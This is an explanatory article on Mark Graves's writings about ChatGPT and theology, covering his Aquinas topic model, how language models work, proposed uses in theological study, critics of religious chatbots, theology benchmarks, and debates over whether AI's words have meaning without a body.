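# Mark Graves on ChatGPT, Large Language Models and Theology

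## Mark Graves, his 2023 articles and the technology they discuss

Mark Graves is an American computer scientist with theological training who writes about what artificial intelligence means for religious thought. He is research director of AI & Faith, a non-profit network that tries to bring the world's religions into debates about the ethics of AI. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, he published a four-page editorial on what the chatbot might mean for theology. That year he also published a second editorial, on what it would mean to consider an AI a person, and a much longer article in which he argued that AI already has a kind of body.

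ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and converse. Graves thinks theologians can use such programs in their work. He also thinks the programs reopen old questions about language and meaning, and about what, if anything, sets human beings apart. Many theologians and scholars of religion answer those questions differently, though only a few are replying to Graves.

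Graves works in a field called "theology and science", whose scholars have spent several decades comparing religious doctrine with scientific findings about nature and human origins. Writing for AI & Faith, he concedes that AI does not raise the questions about the limits of scientific inquiry that cosmology and quantum theory do, but he thinks it offers a new way of looking at human reason and uniqueness.

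### From language processing to theology

Graves earned a doctorate in computer science from the University of Michigan in 1993. In 2005 he added a master's degree in philosophical and systematic theology from the Graduate Theological Union and the Jesuit School of Theology in Berkeley. Systematic theology sets out a religion's doctrines in an ordered, coherent way. His University of San Francisco faculty profile, *Mark Graves*, also lists industry posts at Roam Analytics and Parexel AI Labs, where he worked on natural language processing, the branch of AI that builds software to handle ordinary speech and writing.

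In AI & Faith's *An Interview with Mark Graves on The Making of Moral AI*, which predates ChatGPT, Graves describes growing up on a farm in East Tennessee and attending a Southern Baptist church. He attended a charismatic evangelical congregation while working on the Human Genome Project in Houston, and later converted to Eastern Orthodoxy when he married.

For years he kept the two interests apart. In the ReligionWise podcast episode *Religion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls that he brought them together during a research project on care and compassion in Pasadena, when he realised that he could use AI tools to understand theological texts. He went back to industry to refresh his technical skills, then spent about two years on a fellowship at the University of Notre Dame. At that stage he was asking what AI could do for theology. ChatGPT reversed the question, and he says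 that "now AI is at the point where theology really needs to say something" to the people developing it.

The turn was less sudden than that account suggests. In *Theological Foundations for Moral Artificial Intelligence*, Graves (2022) had already proposed that moral theology should help guide AI development. He sketched a system that could represent itself as a cause of events in nature, as a participant in social life, and as an actor whose choices have ethical consequences. In the older interview he said that he had a vision of how to build a moral AI but that the tools were not quite ready. So he probably had the question before ChatGPT, which removed his reason for leaving it until later.

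He also has practical reasons for the urgency. He told ReligionWise that at recent religion conferences he has heard speakers declare that AI will never do some particular thing, and an AI developer in the room reply that it already does. Developers, in turn, may know little about ethics. In the startups where he worked, a development cycle could last three days, which left a programmer perhaps half an hour to look up an ethical problem, too little time for a theologian's survey of the major ethical theories to help much.

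### The Aquinas topic model

In the earlier half of his programme, which put AI in the service of theology, Graves studied Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose *Summa Theologica* remains a foundation of Catholic thought. *Computational Topic Models for Theological Investigations* (Graves, 2022) used topic modelling, a technique much older than ChatGPT. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a collection of texts into groups of words that tend to occur together, without using predefined groups, then measures how much of each group every text contains.

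In *Topic Modeling*, a chapter written for theologians, Althage (2024) explains the procedure with an imaginary theological library that has lost its subject catalogue. The user chooses a number of topics, and the program randomly assigns every word in every book to one of them. It then rechecks the assignments, moving a word when the words that appear with it fit another topic better. A book full of "grace", "sin" and "redemption" might begin under a topic about the Trinity and end under one about salvation. After many passes, often thousands, the assignments hardly change. The program then produces two tables, one giving the share of each topic in each book and the other the weight of each word in each topic.

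In the standard version the two tables combine in a simple formula:

P(word in a text) = the sum, over all topics, of P(word in the topic) × P(topic in the text)

In an invented example, a passage is 70 per cent a "virtue" topic and 30 per cent a "law" topic, and the word "precept" makes up 0.1 per cent of the first topic and 5 per cent of the second. The model then expects "precept" to make up 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.05 of the passage, or about 1.6 per cent. The program produces only lists of words with numbers attached, and a reader chooses the labels "virtue" and "law".

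Graves built his model from an English translation of the Second Part of the *Summa*, which contains Aquinas's moral theology, including his treatment of the virtues and of law. He then used the model to interpret both Aquinas's text and recent papal encyclicals, the letters in which popes set out Catholic teaching. Althage describes the result as a way to analyse the different facets of complex moral concepts and then investigate their influence on the encyclicals. Shared word patterns can show that a pope and Aquinas discuss similar things in similar terms, but a historian would want more evidence before concluding that Aquinas influenced the pope. Some of the patterns also come from the translator rather than from Aquinas.

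The study also had a more theoretical aim. The American theologian Sallie McFague held that talk about God depends on metaphor. Calling God a father, for example, gives believers an orderly set of ideas about care and authority, but nobody should take the phrase literally. A theological model in McFague's sense keeps the ideas and the metaphor in tension. Graves wrote that before his study it was unclear whether a computational model would preserve that tension or lose it. He concluded that a computational model could preserve it.

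How much this establishes depends on whether the program or its interpreter preserves the metaphors. Althage stresses that a topic model does not understand its words, and that topics acquire meaning only when someone interprets them. She points to two book reviews in which the same topic had a 32 per cent share, though each review dealt with a different side of it. Graves's conclusion holds up well enough if it means only that the word groups leave the metaphors open for a theologian to explore, which fits his own description of the interpretation as "computer-augmented". The stronger claim that the program itself handles metaphor would need different evidence.

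This study is connected to ChatGPT by its underlying theory. To treat a cluster of words as a theme, a scholar has to assume something like distributional semantics, the theory that a word's meaning can be derived from the words and contexts it occurs with. Language models use the same idea and take it much further.

### How a language model produces text

A language model learns from the order of words, which a standard topic model ignores, and it can write sentences, which a topic model cannot. Its developers start with an enormous collection of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). They feed stretches of these tokens to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. For each stretch, the network returns a probability for every token that could come next.

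An untrained network given the opening of Genesis, "In the beginning God created the", rates "heavens" as no more likely than thousands of other words. The training software compares this output with the word that actually follows and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make "heavens" more likely. The usual measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right word. A probability of 2 per cent produces an error of about 3.9, and 60 per cent an error of about 0.5. The software repeats this process across the whole collection of texts, and the errors shrink.

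After training, the network might give "heavens" a probability of 60 per cent and "heaven", the King James wording, 35 per cent, with the rest spread over all other words (these figures are also invented). To write, the program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer passage. "And" comes next, then "the", then "earth". Christoph Heilig, a scholar of text linguistics, writes in *Digital Reformation*, a post that credits GPT-4 as co-author, that such models generate text from "the sequence of most probable words". In practice the program usually draws at random among the likelier words rather than always taking the most probable one, so the same question can get different answers.

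A network at this stage continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore add fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower body of text or for a particular behaviour. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on sample conversations that people had written, and then used people's rankings of alternative answers to make it more likely to give the kind of reply they preferred. According to an article in Christianity Today, every answer therefore depends on both the original text, which includes writing for and against Christianity, and the later human feedback.

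Graves told ReligionWise that there is too little religious writing to train a model on it alone. A system that predicts how proteins fold can learn only from proteins, but a program that talks to people about their lives needs a general command of language, which it can get only from a much larger and less wholesome body of text. Builders of religious chatbots therefore start with a general model and train it further. Graves thinks this later training, which the big companies mostly direct at safety, could also serve spiritual health. He worries that users cannot tell whether an app was trained with that kind of care or put together over a long weekend.

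Training a language model to predict the next word rewards likely sentences whether or not they are true, and human feedback only partly corrects this. As a result, language models can produce fluent statements that are false or invented, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Is ChatGPT intelligent?* (Patheos, 2023), Ted Peters, an emeritus professor at the Graduate Theological Union, repeats an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker. ChatGPT stated that the United States had had four female presidents, including Luci Baines Johnson, in office from 1973 to 1977. Later chatbots can search the web and check their arithmetic with other software, so the ChatGPT of early 2023, which Graves first wrote about, is a poor guide to how often current systems make such mistakes.

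### The 2023 publications and the editorial series

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Graves's first response, *ChatGPT's Significance for Theology* (2023), appeared in the journal *Theology and Science*, volume 21, issue 2, pages 201 to 204. Peters, who co-edits the journal, quoted it in his Patheos post of 2 May 2023, calling the piece "forthcoming" and Graves "a hybrid computer scientist and theologian". According to Graves's summary for AI & Faith, the editorial discusses the possible impact of generative AI on theological education, systematic theology, theological scholarship and theologies of culture, which study what a culture's works and practices express about religious concerns. Because it covers these four areas in only four pages, it is fairer to read it as a set of proposals than as a worked-out case.

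The next issue carried *What Does It Mean to Consider AI a Person?* (2023), on pages 348 to 353, in which Graves turned from the technology's uses to its status. He stated his views most fully that year in *Embodied Experience in Socially Participatory Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science (volume 58, issue 4, pages 928 to 951). The article argues that even an AI without a robot's limbs experiences its world through a body, made up of hardware, software, computation and the sociotechnical systems (people, technology and organisations that shape one another) in which it takes part. It is a better starting point than the editorials for testing Graves's reasoning, because it has room to define its terms and they do not.

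Both editorials belong to a series that AI & Faith produces with the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences in Berkeley. Peters and Robert John Russell edit *Theology and Science* on the center's behalf. AI & Faith lists nine pieces in the series from 2023 to 2026, of which Graves wrote five alone and two with others. The series represents more than one religion. The third piece, "Truth and Regret" (2023), by Ali-Reza Bhojani and Marcus Schwarting, discusses language models, the Quran and misinformation.

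Three more articles followed in 2024. Graves and four colleagues wrote "Compassionate AI and the Alignment Problem". The alignment problem is the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. John Slattery and Brian Green wrote "Encountering Artificial Intelligence in the Catholic Tradition", which introduced a book by a Vatican-sponsored research group, and Graves alone wrote "Framing Theological Investigations of Near-Future AI".

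In 2025 Graves joined Jane Compson, Peter Hershock and Nikki Mirghafori for "A Middle Path for AI Ethics?", a set of Buddhist reflections. He then published "Moral Attention Is All You Need". Its title plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the network design behind ChatGPT. In that design, "attention" calculates how much each earlier word counts towards predicting the next. *Generative AI and Theology* (2026), his most recent piece, is a seven-page retrospective on the three years since ChatGPT appeared.

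## What language models can and cannot do for theologians

In his summary for AI & Faith, Graves lists the four areas his editorial covers but doesn't argue for them. The passage Ted Peters quoted in his Patheos post gives the reasoning for two of them, education and scholarship. Graves's later interviews and articles are a better guide to the other two, systematic theology and theologies of culture.

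### Graduate study and the slide rule

Graves supposes that a language model has been fine-tuned for one area of theology. A graduate student could ask it detailed questions about how several scholars' positions compare, and practise writing and speaking with immediate feedback. A student of the Eucharist, say, might ask where Luther, Zwingli and Calvin disagree about Christ's presence in the bread, then ask for objections to a draft paragraph on Calvin. Graves adds that students "would still need to formulate their own arguments". He compares the gain in efficiency to the physical sciences' move from slide rules to calculators and then to supercomputers.

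A slide rule multiplies numbers to about three digits, and the user has to place the decimal point. A calculator gives more digits, faster. Supercomputers run simulations, of the weather for instance, that nobody could finish by hand, so scientists can take up new questions as well as answer old ones sooner. If language models did the same for theology, a student might trace a doctrine through several hundred authors, rather than the twenty they could manage unaided.

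Graves has since pointed out the weakness in this comparison. On ReligionWise he said that people tend to believe machines because calculators are usually better at maths than they are, but that generative AI lacks this reliability. A physicist doesn't need to check a calculator's multiplication, but a student who asks a model how Calvin differed from Zwingli needs to check the answer by reading both. This checking takes up some of the time the model saves. Confirming a quotation is quick, but confirming that a summary of a book is fair takes about as long as reading the book.

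Peters had already asked ChatGPT for a sermon on grace, a subject he knows well, and declared himself "stunned, astonished, flabbergasted" by the result. In response to the passage, he joked that he had lost his job as a preacher and had now lost his job as a professor too, because graduate students would no longer need him. Peters leaves out Graves's condition that students must form their own arguments. They would still need someone to teach them how and to judge whether they have succeeded.

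Still, the condition protects professors less than it seems to, because it doesn't specify who does the teaching. Graves expects the model to give feedback on students' work. If that feedback became good enough, a department might well need fewer supervisors, though it would find it harder to do without people who know enough to notice a wrong answer.

The sermon, for example, quotes Ephesians and James correctly and gives a conventional Protestant account in which good works grow from grace as fruit grows on a tree. But it also states that grace sets Christianity apart from other religions, which a specialist in Hindu devotion or Pure Land Buddhism would dispute. A student without that background would probably accept this claim. Peters faced a similar problem as co-editor of *Theology and Science*. Its publisher was considering making journal editors responsible for fact-checking, and he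 could not imagine taking that on.

### Augustine, Aquinas and new ideas

In Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?*, Graves said that "there's not much that's been new in theology for, like, 800 years", and that generative AI could help theologians move beyond established ideas. He imagined one chatbot trained on the works of Augustine (354–430) and another on those of Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274). Theologians could have the two discuss a topic such as the nature of evil, and look through the exchange for fruitful questions. Graves compares the randomness in a model's output to a question from a novice student or a young child that prompts a new way of thinking.

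The remark about 800 years is hard to defend if he means it literally, because it leaves out the Reformation. Graves's own articles draw on a recent Lutheran theologian, Philip Hefner, who described human beings as "created co-creators". The example might also disappoint, since Aquinas took much of his account of evil from Augustine, and both describe evil as a lack of good. But the proposed chatbots have one advantage over the editorial's research assistant, because they only have to provoke a question. If the Augustine chatbot produces a thought that Augustine never had, a theologian may still find it useful, provided nobody cites it as Augustine's.

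Graves gave a more careful account of novelty in AI and Faith's *Theological Frontiers for AI Creativity*, which grew out of a conference panel in June 2025. He borrows a typology from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden:

- Combinatorial creativity joins old ideas in new ways.
- Exploratory creativity works out the possibilities within an existing way of thinking.
- Transformational creativity changes the way of thinking itself, so that people can conceive of something they would previously have called impossible.

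Graves judged AI good at combinatorial and exploratory creativity. A staged conversation between Augustine and Aquinas would be combinatorial, while working out what Aquinas's principles imply for a case he never considered would be exploratory. Graves called transformational creativity "aspirational" for AI and added that most humans lack it too.

He supported this with a small experiment. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each to write a prompt that would show off a chatbot's creativity, then fed the prompts back to them. The models described a history without electricity, a menu for people in 2150 who can taste emotions, and a world where emotions are small clockwork creatures. Graves saw combination and exploration in the results, which seems right. He also credited the models with the creative intention behind their responses. Three examples that he judged himself are weak evidence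 of intention, particularly since each model had been told to be creative.

The two proposals are also in some tension, because breaking theology out of an 800-year-old box sounds like transformational creativity, which Graves said AI did not yet have. They are compatible if the model supplies odd combinations and a theologian uses them to transform theology, and the comparison with a child's question suggests that he means something like this. He adds that transformational creativity that depends on divine inspiration may be unavailable to AI, although AI might help people interpret a revelation. By 2025 he made only a modest claim about the editorial's main subject, saying that he saw benefits to using AI for theological scholarship, "at least".

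Theologies of culture treat AI as an object of study. Graves observed on ReligionWise that people with no religion describe advanced technology as saving them, in terms similar to those religions use for salvation or escape from rebirth. He also notes that society decides what counts as creative, and that opinions of a work may change once people learn that AI made it. A theologian could study such reactions without relying on a chatbot's accuracy.

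### Religious chatbots and their critics

Much of the theological criticism concerns chatbots that people consult about their faith, and Graves shares a good deal of it. He sees some benefit in these chatbots, since people may feel more comfortable asking a machine a simple question than asking a religious institution, and may then find it easier to approach a pastor. But he says that language models are bad at admitting ignorance and referring users to someone better qualified. When a conversation goes well, users naturally come to trust the chatbot and take the conversation deeper, further from anything the designers planned for.

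The training text adds to the problem. Graves imagines that some of the people who hurriedly assembled it would be "horrified" to see it used for relationship advice, let alone spiritual advice. There is too little religious writing to train a fluent model on that alone, and anyone selecting it must decide, for example, whether an app for evangelicals should include papal encyclicals.

Later research supports his concern about bias, though the bias runs in several directions. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* describes Bible Society research suggesting that popular Bible chatbots mostly reflect American evangelical approaches. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that a consortium of universities found that general-purpose models sideline religious perspectives and steer people who ask about conversion towards some faiths and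 away from others. David Wingate, one of the researchers, told Deseret News (2026) that the team had thought atheism or agnosticism might come out ahead, but the models most favoured Catholicism and most disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. He named the training text as one possible cause.

Graves calls it "unethical" for an AI system to pretend to be a human, as apps do when they identify themselves as a biblical character. His own Augustine chatbot would not deceive people in a seminar where everyone knows what it is, but it might if a company offered it to the public as Augustine.

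Noreen Herzfeld, who teaches theology and computer science at Saint John's University in Minnesota, worries most about hallucination. She told Scientific American that religious chatbots will "make stuff up", and that people who believe the inventions are in the Quran or the New Testament could be severely misled. An invented verse can do more harm than most errors because believers give the exact words of scripture an authority they give to little else. Bobby Gruenewald, who runs the Bible platform YouVersion, has a similar concern. In Christian Today's *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder*, he said his company would fully adopt AI only once it was confident that the technology was safe and accurate.

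Developers can make a chatbot invent less by having it look up the real text before it answers, but a chatbot that quotes accurately can still give terrible advice. Gita GPT, citing the Bhagavad Gita, has condoned killing to protect one's dharma, or duty. The god Krishna does urge a warrior to fight in that poem, so a chatbot could support such advice with accurate quotations.

Thomas Arnold, a visiting scholar of technology ethics at Tufts University, is more concerned with the people selling the chatbots. He expects some to seek money and attention by "ascribing some type of revelatory quality" to them. Rabey (2026), in *New Jesus avatar joins AI-powered religious app boom*, describes a product called Jesus Interactive, whose slogan is "Heaven at your fingertips". Its makers deny that the avatar is a theological claim and call it a "devotional interface". They don't go as far as Arnold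 predicted, but the slogan gives users some encouragement to see the avatar as revelatory.

Ilia Delio, who chairs theology at Villanova University, calls religious chatbots "shortcuts to God" and believes they undermine the spiritual benefits that people have traditionally gained from long, direct engagement with religious texts. On this view, even a chatbot that never made a mistake would do harm, because it would replace the slow reading that changes the reader. Graves's condition only partly answers Delio's objection, since a student could build an original argument entirely from a model's summaries. Whether such a student loses anything is partly an empirical question. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) also raise it in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, noting that struggling with a difficulty seems to deepen comprehension,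 but they did not design their study to answer it.

Delio, Arnold and Herzfeld were commenting on religious chatbots in general, not on Graves's editorial, in an article for which Graves was also interviewed. Peters did answer the editorial, though only as a joke. *Can AI ‘Know’ God?*, a summary of a doctoral dissertation proposed to the Evangelical Theological Society, also answers it. The summary cites Graves's 2023 work with approval for showing that AI can make theology more accessible and widen the scope of its analysis, then argues that AI imitates only the outward form of theology.

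The dissertation compares texts from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and a combination of Perplexity and DeepSeek with the work of theologians including Wolfhart Pannenberg and Paul Tillich. It examines their sources, methods, biases and spiritual depth, among other things. The author finds the chatbots fast and analytically strong, but says they cannot have spiritual experiences, exercise moral discernment, undergo personal transformation or receive revelation.

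Comparing texts cannot establish that on its own. If a chatbot reproduces the outward form well, the difference must lie in who or what wrote the text. The argument is stronger as a claim about what theology is. The medieval philosopher Anselm called it "faith seeking understanding", a definition Graves quotes, and a program without faith could not do theology in that sense even if its sentences matched Tillich's. This is mostly compatible with the editorial's case for research tools, since a student can use a tool that has no faith. The main disagreement is about the future. The dissertation calls the incapacity inherent, while Graves, asked about AI that could hold spiritual conversations and grow, replied "who are we to say" that God could not use it.

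### Tests of theological competence

Marcin Trepczyński, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, has tested something close to the academic work that Graves had in mind. In *Testing AI as a Rational Theologian* (2024), he listed the skills a theologian needs to reason well, set criteria for each, and wrote tasks to match. In 2023 he tried the tasks on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Bing Chat, Bard and Llama 2. He then revised them into nine groups and in summer 2024 gave them to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini 1.5. The chatbots had to interpret difficult biblical passages, find faults in theological arguments and construct their own. ChatGPT scored 86 per cent and Gemini 84 per cent.

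Both chatbots were liable to invent quotations from theological sources and make mistakes in logic, which are more serious faults in a research assistant than those totals suggest. Trepczyński concluded that general models need no extra theological training to give satisfactory answers, so Graves's fine-tuned model may be unnecessary for ordinary questions, though it could still help with specialised work. Trepczyński cites research by Bruno Banelli and Ines Skelac in which a Llama 3 model assessed theological arguments better after training on the writings of Pope Benedict XVI.

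The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, published its *AI Christian Benchmark* in September 2025. Its staff asked the free versions of seven AI platforms seven common questions, such as "Did Jesus rise from the dead?", without adding any context. Seven Christian scholars graded the answers out of 100. A score of 65 meant broad agreement with the Nicene Creed, the ancient statement of belief that most churches share, and 80 meant agreement with the organisation's own Protestant emphases.

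DeepSeek R1 came first and Perplexity a close second. The report describes both as guiding readers towards Christianity, and Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and a model it calls Llama 3.7 as leading them away from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave several religions roughly equal space. These categories are loose. Mike Graham, who ran the project, put Claude in the "all sides" group on a podcast from The Gospel Coalition.

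The scores measure how a platform answers when nobody tells it which tradition to speak for. The organisation accepts that every platform could score 100 if the user specified a creed, which any theologian would know to do. It blames the differences on the companies' alignment teams, the staff who shape a model's behaviour, and treats repeated opening sentences as a sign of human interference. That inference is weak because a program that favours probable words will often begin the same way and, according to the report, the platforms draw on different sources, with Grok relying heavily on X and Reddit.

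Skytland and colleagues, most of whom work for the church technology company Gloo, found a similar pattern in 20 models in December 2025. They asked the models 807 questions about matters such as health, money and faith, and had AI judges score the answers by general criteria and then by Christian ones. The average score was 78 by the general criteria and 61 by the Christian ones. On faith it fell from 79 to 48, while scores on factual questions stayed high. When asked how to forgive a friend, a typical model suggested journaling and a therapist, whereas a better answer by the Christian criteria cited Ephesians and recommended prayer. Because the judges marked down answers that left out Christian reasoning, the drop reflects the models' default outlook more than any ignorance of theology.

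The most useful test for Graves's proposal is *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026), which gave 14 models 120 scenarios about Christian doctrine and pastoral care, with some reworded to check consistency. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were current that spring. They averaged 87 out of 100 with no special instructions and 91 when told to cite only what they could support and to refer people in danger to human help. The score for appropriate referrals rose from 86 to 97, so developers can do a good deal about Graves's complaint that models seldom send users to someone better qualified.

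Chao also told the models to compare Christian perspectives, which is close to what Graves wants students to do. With this instruction, the average score slipped to 89. The most common fault was inventing claims about sources, which the judges flagged 54 times in 2,198 answers, or about once in every 40. The scores of two of the best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, changed by less than a tenth of a point, while the score of the weaker Seed 2.0 Lite fell by 8.5 points.

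All these marks are probably too generous, because the judges were language models. When Chao had GPT-5.4 play reviewers from five Christian traditions, it gave lower marks in 92 per cent of cases, by about nine points on average. It is still unknown how human theologians would have marked the same answers.

On ReligionWise, about three years after ChatGPT appeared, Graves remarked that AI was perhaps "plateauing a little bit". In general it was not, since models kept improving quickly through 2026. Progress in theology is harder to judge because each test uses its own questions and scale. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 67, 68 and 66 on Gloo's Christian criteria. These scores do look like a plateau, but they largely reflect an outlook that developers encourage, and could stay flat however capable the models became. Trepczyński published his tasks so that others could try them on newer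 chatbots, and running them on today's models would be a fairer test of whether the invented quotations and faulty logic of 2024 have gone.

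## Whether a language model's words have meaning without a human body

A chatbot can score well on questions about the Eucharist even though it has never eaten bread. Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich who studies AI and digital religion, thinks such answers involve no understanding. "A chatbot is just a correlation machine," she told Scientific American. It remixes words from its training text according to how likely each is to follow the last, and she distinguishes this from "understanding and explaining a doctrine".

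### Why words might need a world

The symbol grounding problem is the puzzle of how symbols get their meaning if only other symbols define them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated it in 1990 with the example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary whose definitions are all in Chinese. Every word leads only to more words. A model trained on text is in much the same position, though it has far more text to learn from. Without ever encountering bread, it can learn that "bread" goes with "broken", "daily" and "wine", and produce a competent paragraph on communion.

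The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a related argument in her lecture slides. She follows Ferdinand de Saussure in treating language as a system of signs, each of which pairs a form with a meaning. Because language models are trained to predict strings of text, she argues, they learn the forms but not the meanings.

Adding sensors may not give a program's words meaning. Lumbreras (2022), in *Lessons from the Quest for Artificial Consciousness*, imagines a digital light sensor that sends 1 for light and 0 for dark, and a temperature sensor that sends 1 for warm and 0 for cold. The machine receives the same 1 from both, and only the engineers' convention makes one of them about light. She also imagines a database recording that an insect has a head, a thorax and an abdomen, and that a computer has a processor, memory and peripherals. The program represents these only as two things with three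 parts each. Extra labels such as "animal" or "machine" add relations among the labels but don't connect them to any actual insect.

Lumbreras, an engineer at Comillas Pontifical University in Spain, thinks the missing element is qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as warmth on the skin. She therefore denies that Sophia, a robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen, is embodied. Sophia has sensors and moving parts, but Lumbreras sees no reason to think it feels anything through them, and she says embodiment takes far more than a metaphorical body.

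Marius Dorobantu, a theologian at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, says in *Could Robots Become Religious?* (2024) that language models learn which words are likely to appear near which others, not concepts or objects. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's verdict that this is syntax without semantics. Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. Dorobantu is less sure than Searle that no AI could ever become sentient.

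Dorobantu's *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* (2024) adds a warning about vocabulary. "Learning", applied to a person, usually implies awareness of acquiring a skill, but computer scientists use the word without that implication. Dorobantu calls such terms "suitcase words", a phrase he takes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and says the suitcase is empty when the word describes a machine. He also argues that people understand a friend who says "I'm hurt" because they have been hurt themselves. A machine could predict and answer the remark without knowing, in the fullest sense, what the friend is going through.

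Noreen Herzfeld's objection is more about relationships. Bell (2026), reviewing Herzfeld's 2023 book *The Artifice of Intelligence*, notes that whether AI will become "human" is not her central concern. *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* (Dorobantu, 2022) summarizes an earlier book of hers as arguing that people build AI because they long for someone to relate to, and that the attempt must fail because AI cannot relate authentically. The notes to her episode of The UpWords Podcast contrast Christianity's strong theology of embodiment with a world dominated by "language and the cloud". Applied to meaning, her view suggests that "forgive" gets its sense from people who can injure and help one another, and that a chatbot uses the word without that sense.

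Graves replies to some of these critics in his *Zygon* article, though none of them is responding to him. He cites Herzfeld, Dorobantu and Lumbreras for the view that meaning needs material grounding. He agrees that grounding matters but says that it "extends beyond physicality".

### Symbols, statistics and the company words keep

Supporters of embodied cognition hold that thinking depends on having a body that perceives and acts in a world. Critics of AI add that AI has no body, and conclude that it cannot think in this way. In *Embodied Experience in Socially Participatory Artificial Intelligence*, Graves accepts that thinking depends on a body but disputes the claim that AI has none.

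Graves starts with two ways of building AI. Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols by logical rules. A symbolic program might record that a photograph shows a tree as "type(IMAGE-541) = Tree". Someone has decided in advance that the world contains trees and that the symbol "Tree" stands for them. Statistical AI instead learns patterns from data. In Google's image search, Graves says, the representation of "tree" depends on pictures that people around the world have uploaded over many years.

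Lumbreras's insect database is symbolic AI, and Graves would largely agree with her about it. He says that symbols with no internal structure get their meaning only from their relations with other symbols. He thinks statistical systems do better because their representations have a complex structure that comes from the data.

For language, the statistical approach rests on distributional semantics, the theory behind Graves's Aquinas topic model. The linguist J. R. Firth gave it a slogan in 1957, that you know a word by the company it keeps. In an invented example, a program counts how often three words appear near "table", "drink" and "court":

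| | table | drink | court |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| wine | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| verdict | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Each row is a list of numbers, or vector, and a standard formula measures how alike two vectors are:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top half of the fraction multiplies the matching counts and adds the results. The bottom half multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, each of which is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. For "bread" and "wine" this gives 53 / (8.06 × 7.81), or about 0.84. For "bread" and "verdict" it gives 8 / (8.06 × 9.06), or about 0.11. The program has placed "bread" near "wine" and far from "verdict" using only counts. Language models learn vectors with many more numbers during training and adjust them to the surrounding sentence, so "bread" in a recipe gets a different vector from "bread" in a liturgy.

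This answers half of Lumbreras's point. With enough text, a program can distinguish "thorax" from "processor" because "thorax" appears near words like "wings" and "larva". But it could learn precisely how "thorax" relates to all other words without ever encountering an insect, just as a Chinese dictionary with perfect cross-references still explains Chinese words only with other Chinese words.

### Peirce's signs and the definition of experience

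To connect words with the world, Graves turns to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. For Peirce, anything open to interpretation can be a sign, and whatever nothing can interpret has no meaning. He distinguished signs by their relation to the objects they represent:

- An icon resembles its object, as a painting or a map does.
- An index has a real connection to its object, often a causal one. A fingerprint and a weather vane are indices.
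- A symbol represents its object through social convention, as a word does.

Bender treats a sign as a pair of form and meaning, so on that view a model that learns only forms lacks the meanings. Graves uses Peirce's account, in which meaning comes from interpretation. He can therefore ask what a system does with a sign, and a language model plainly does something with words.

He takes his account of experience from two later writers. The philosopher John E. Smith defined experience as repeated encounters with what exists, and the theologian Denis Edwards included in it both the encounter and its interpretation. Graves then reasons as follows:

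1. Experience consists of encountering something and interpreting it.
2. An AI system encounters its environment as data.
3. Its algorithms and models interpret the data by relating them to things the system could do.
4. So the system "has experience (or at least proto-experience)".

The conclusion follows from Graves's definition, but the definition leaves out feeling, which Lumbreras thinks grounds meaning. Graves knows this and sets subjectivity aside, describing an AI that experiences its world without a self that knows it is doing so. He is less careful when he compares AI to the bat in Thomas Nagel's essay and says humans lack awareness of what it would be like to be an AI. Nagel assumed there is something it is like to be a bat, but Graves's definition gives no reason to assume the same of a chatbot.

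He also concedes that both kinds of AI have trouble maintaining "ready causal connections to their environment". This weakens his case, since a causal connection typically makes a sign an index. A model that has processed only text has many symbols but few indices. Graves (2021) had himself warned in *Emergent Models for Moral AI Spirituality* that interpretation without sensory encounter loses its connection to the real world.

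His best reply is probably that text is a kind of index too. People wrote about bread because they had baked it, eaten it or gone without it, and their sentences are traces of those experiences, as a footprint is a trace of a foot. Most people know Antarctica only through such traces, and we don't say the word is meaningless to them. The comparison is imperfect because those people, unlike a language model, have felt cold.

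In his 2022 article on moral AI, Graves grants that Searle and others "convincingly identify" things missing from AI, including engagement with the world, but says they underrate how much these capacities depend on society and upbringing, even in humans. A child learns "grace" or "justice" mostly from how other people talk, which is closer to a language model's situation than learning "hot" from a stove is.

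### The body in four levels

Graves describes the AI body by comparing it with four levels of the human being:

| AI level | Human level | How Graves compares them |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Physical | Computers, and sometimes robots or networked devices, do nothing until software runs, just as a body's atoms are inert without biological processes. |
| Software | Biological | Programs drive the hardware and coordinate its activity, sometimes across many locations. |
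| Computation | Psychological | Data, algorithms and models correspond to perception, behaviour and interpretation. |
| Sociotechnical systems | Social | AI deals with people, organisations and other software, most fully when it can use natural language. |

Graves compares software to biology, rather than to the mind as many people do. He places the mind's counterpart one level above software, in computation. In his account, humans also have a fifth level, of ideals and values. AI has no such level of its own, so he looks to its participation in human society as a way to introduce morality.

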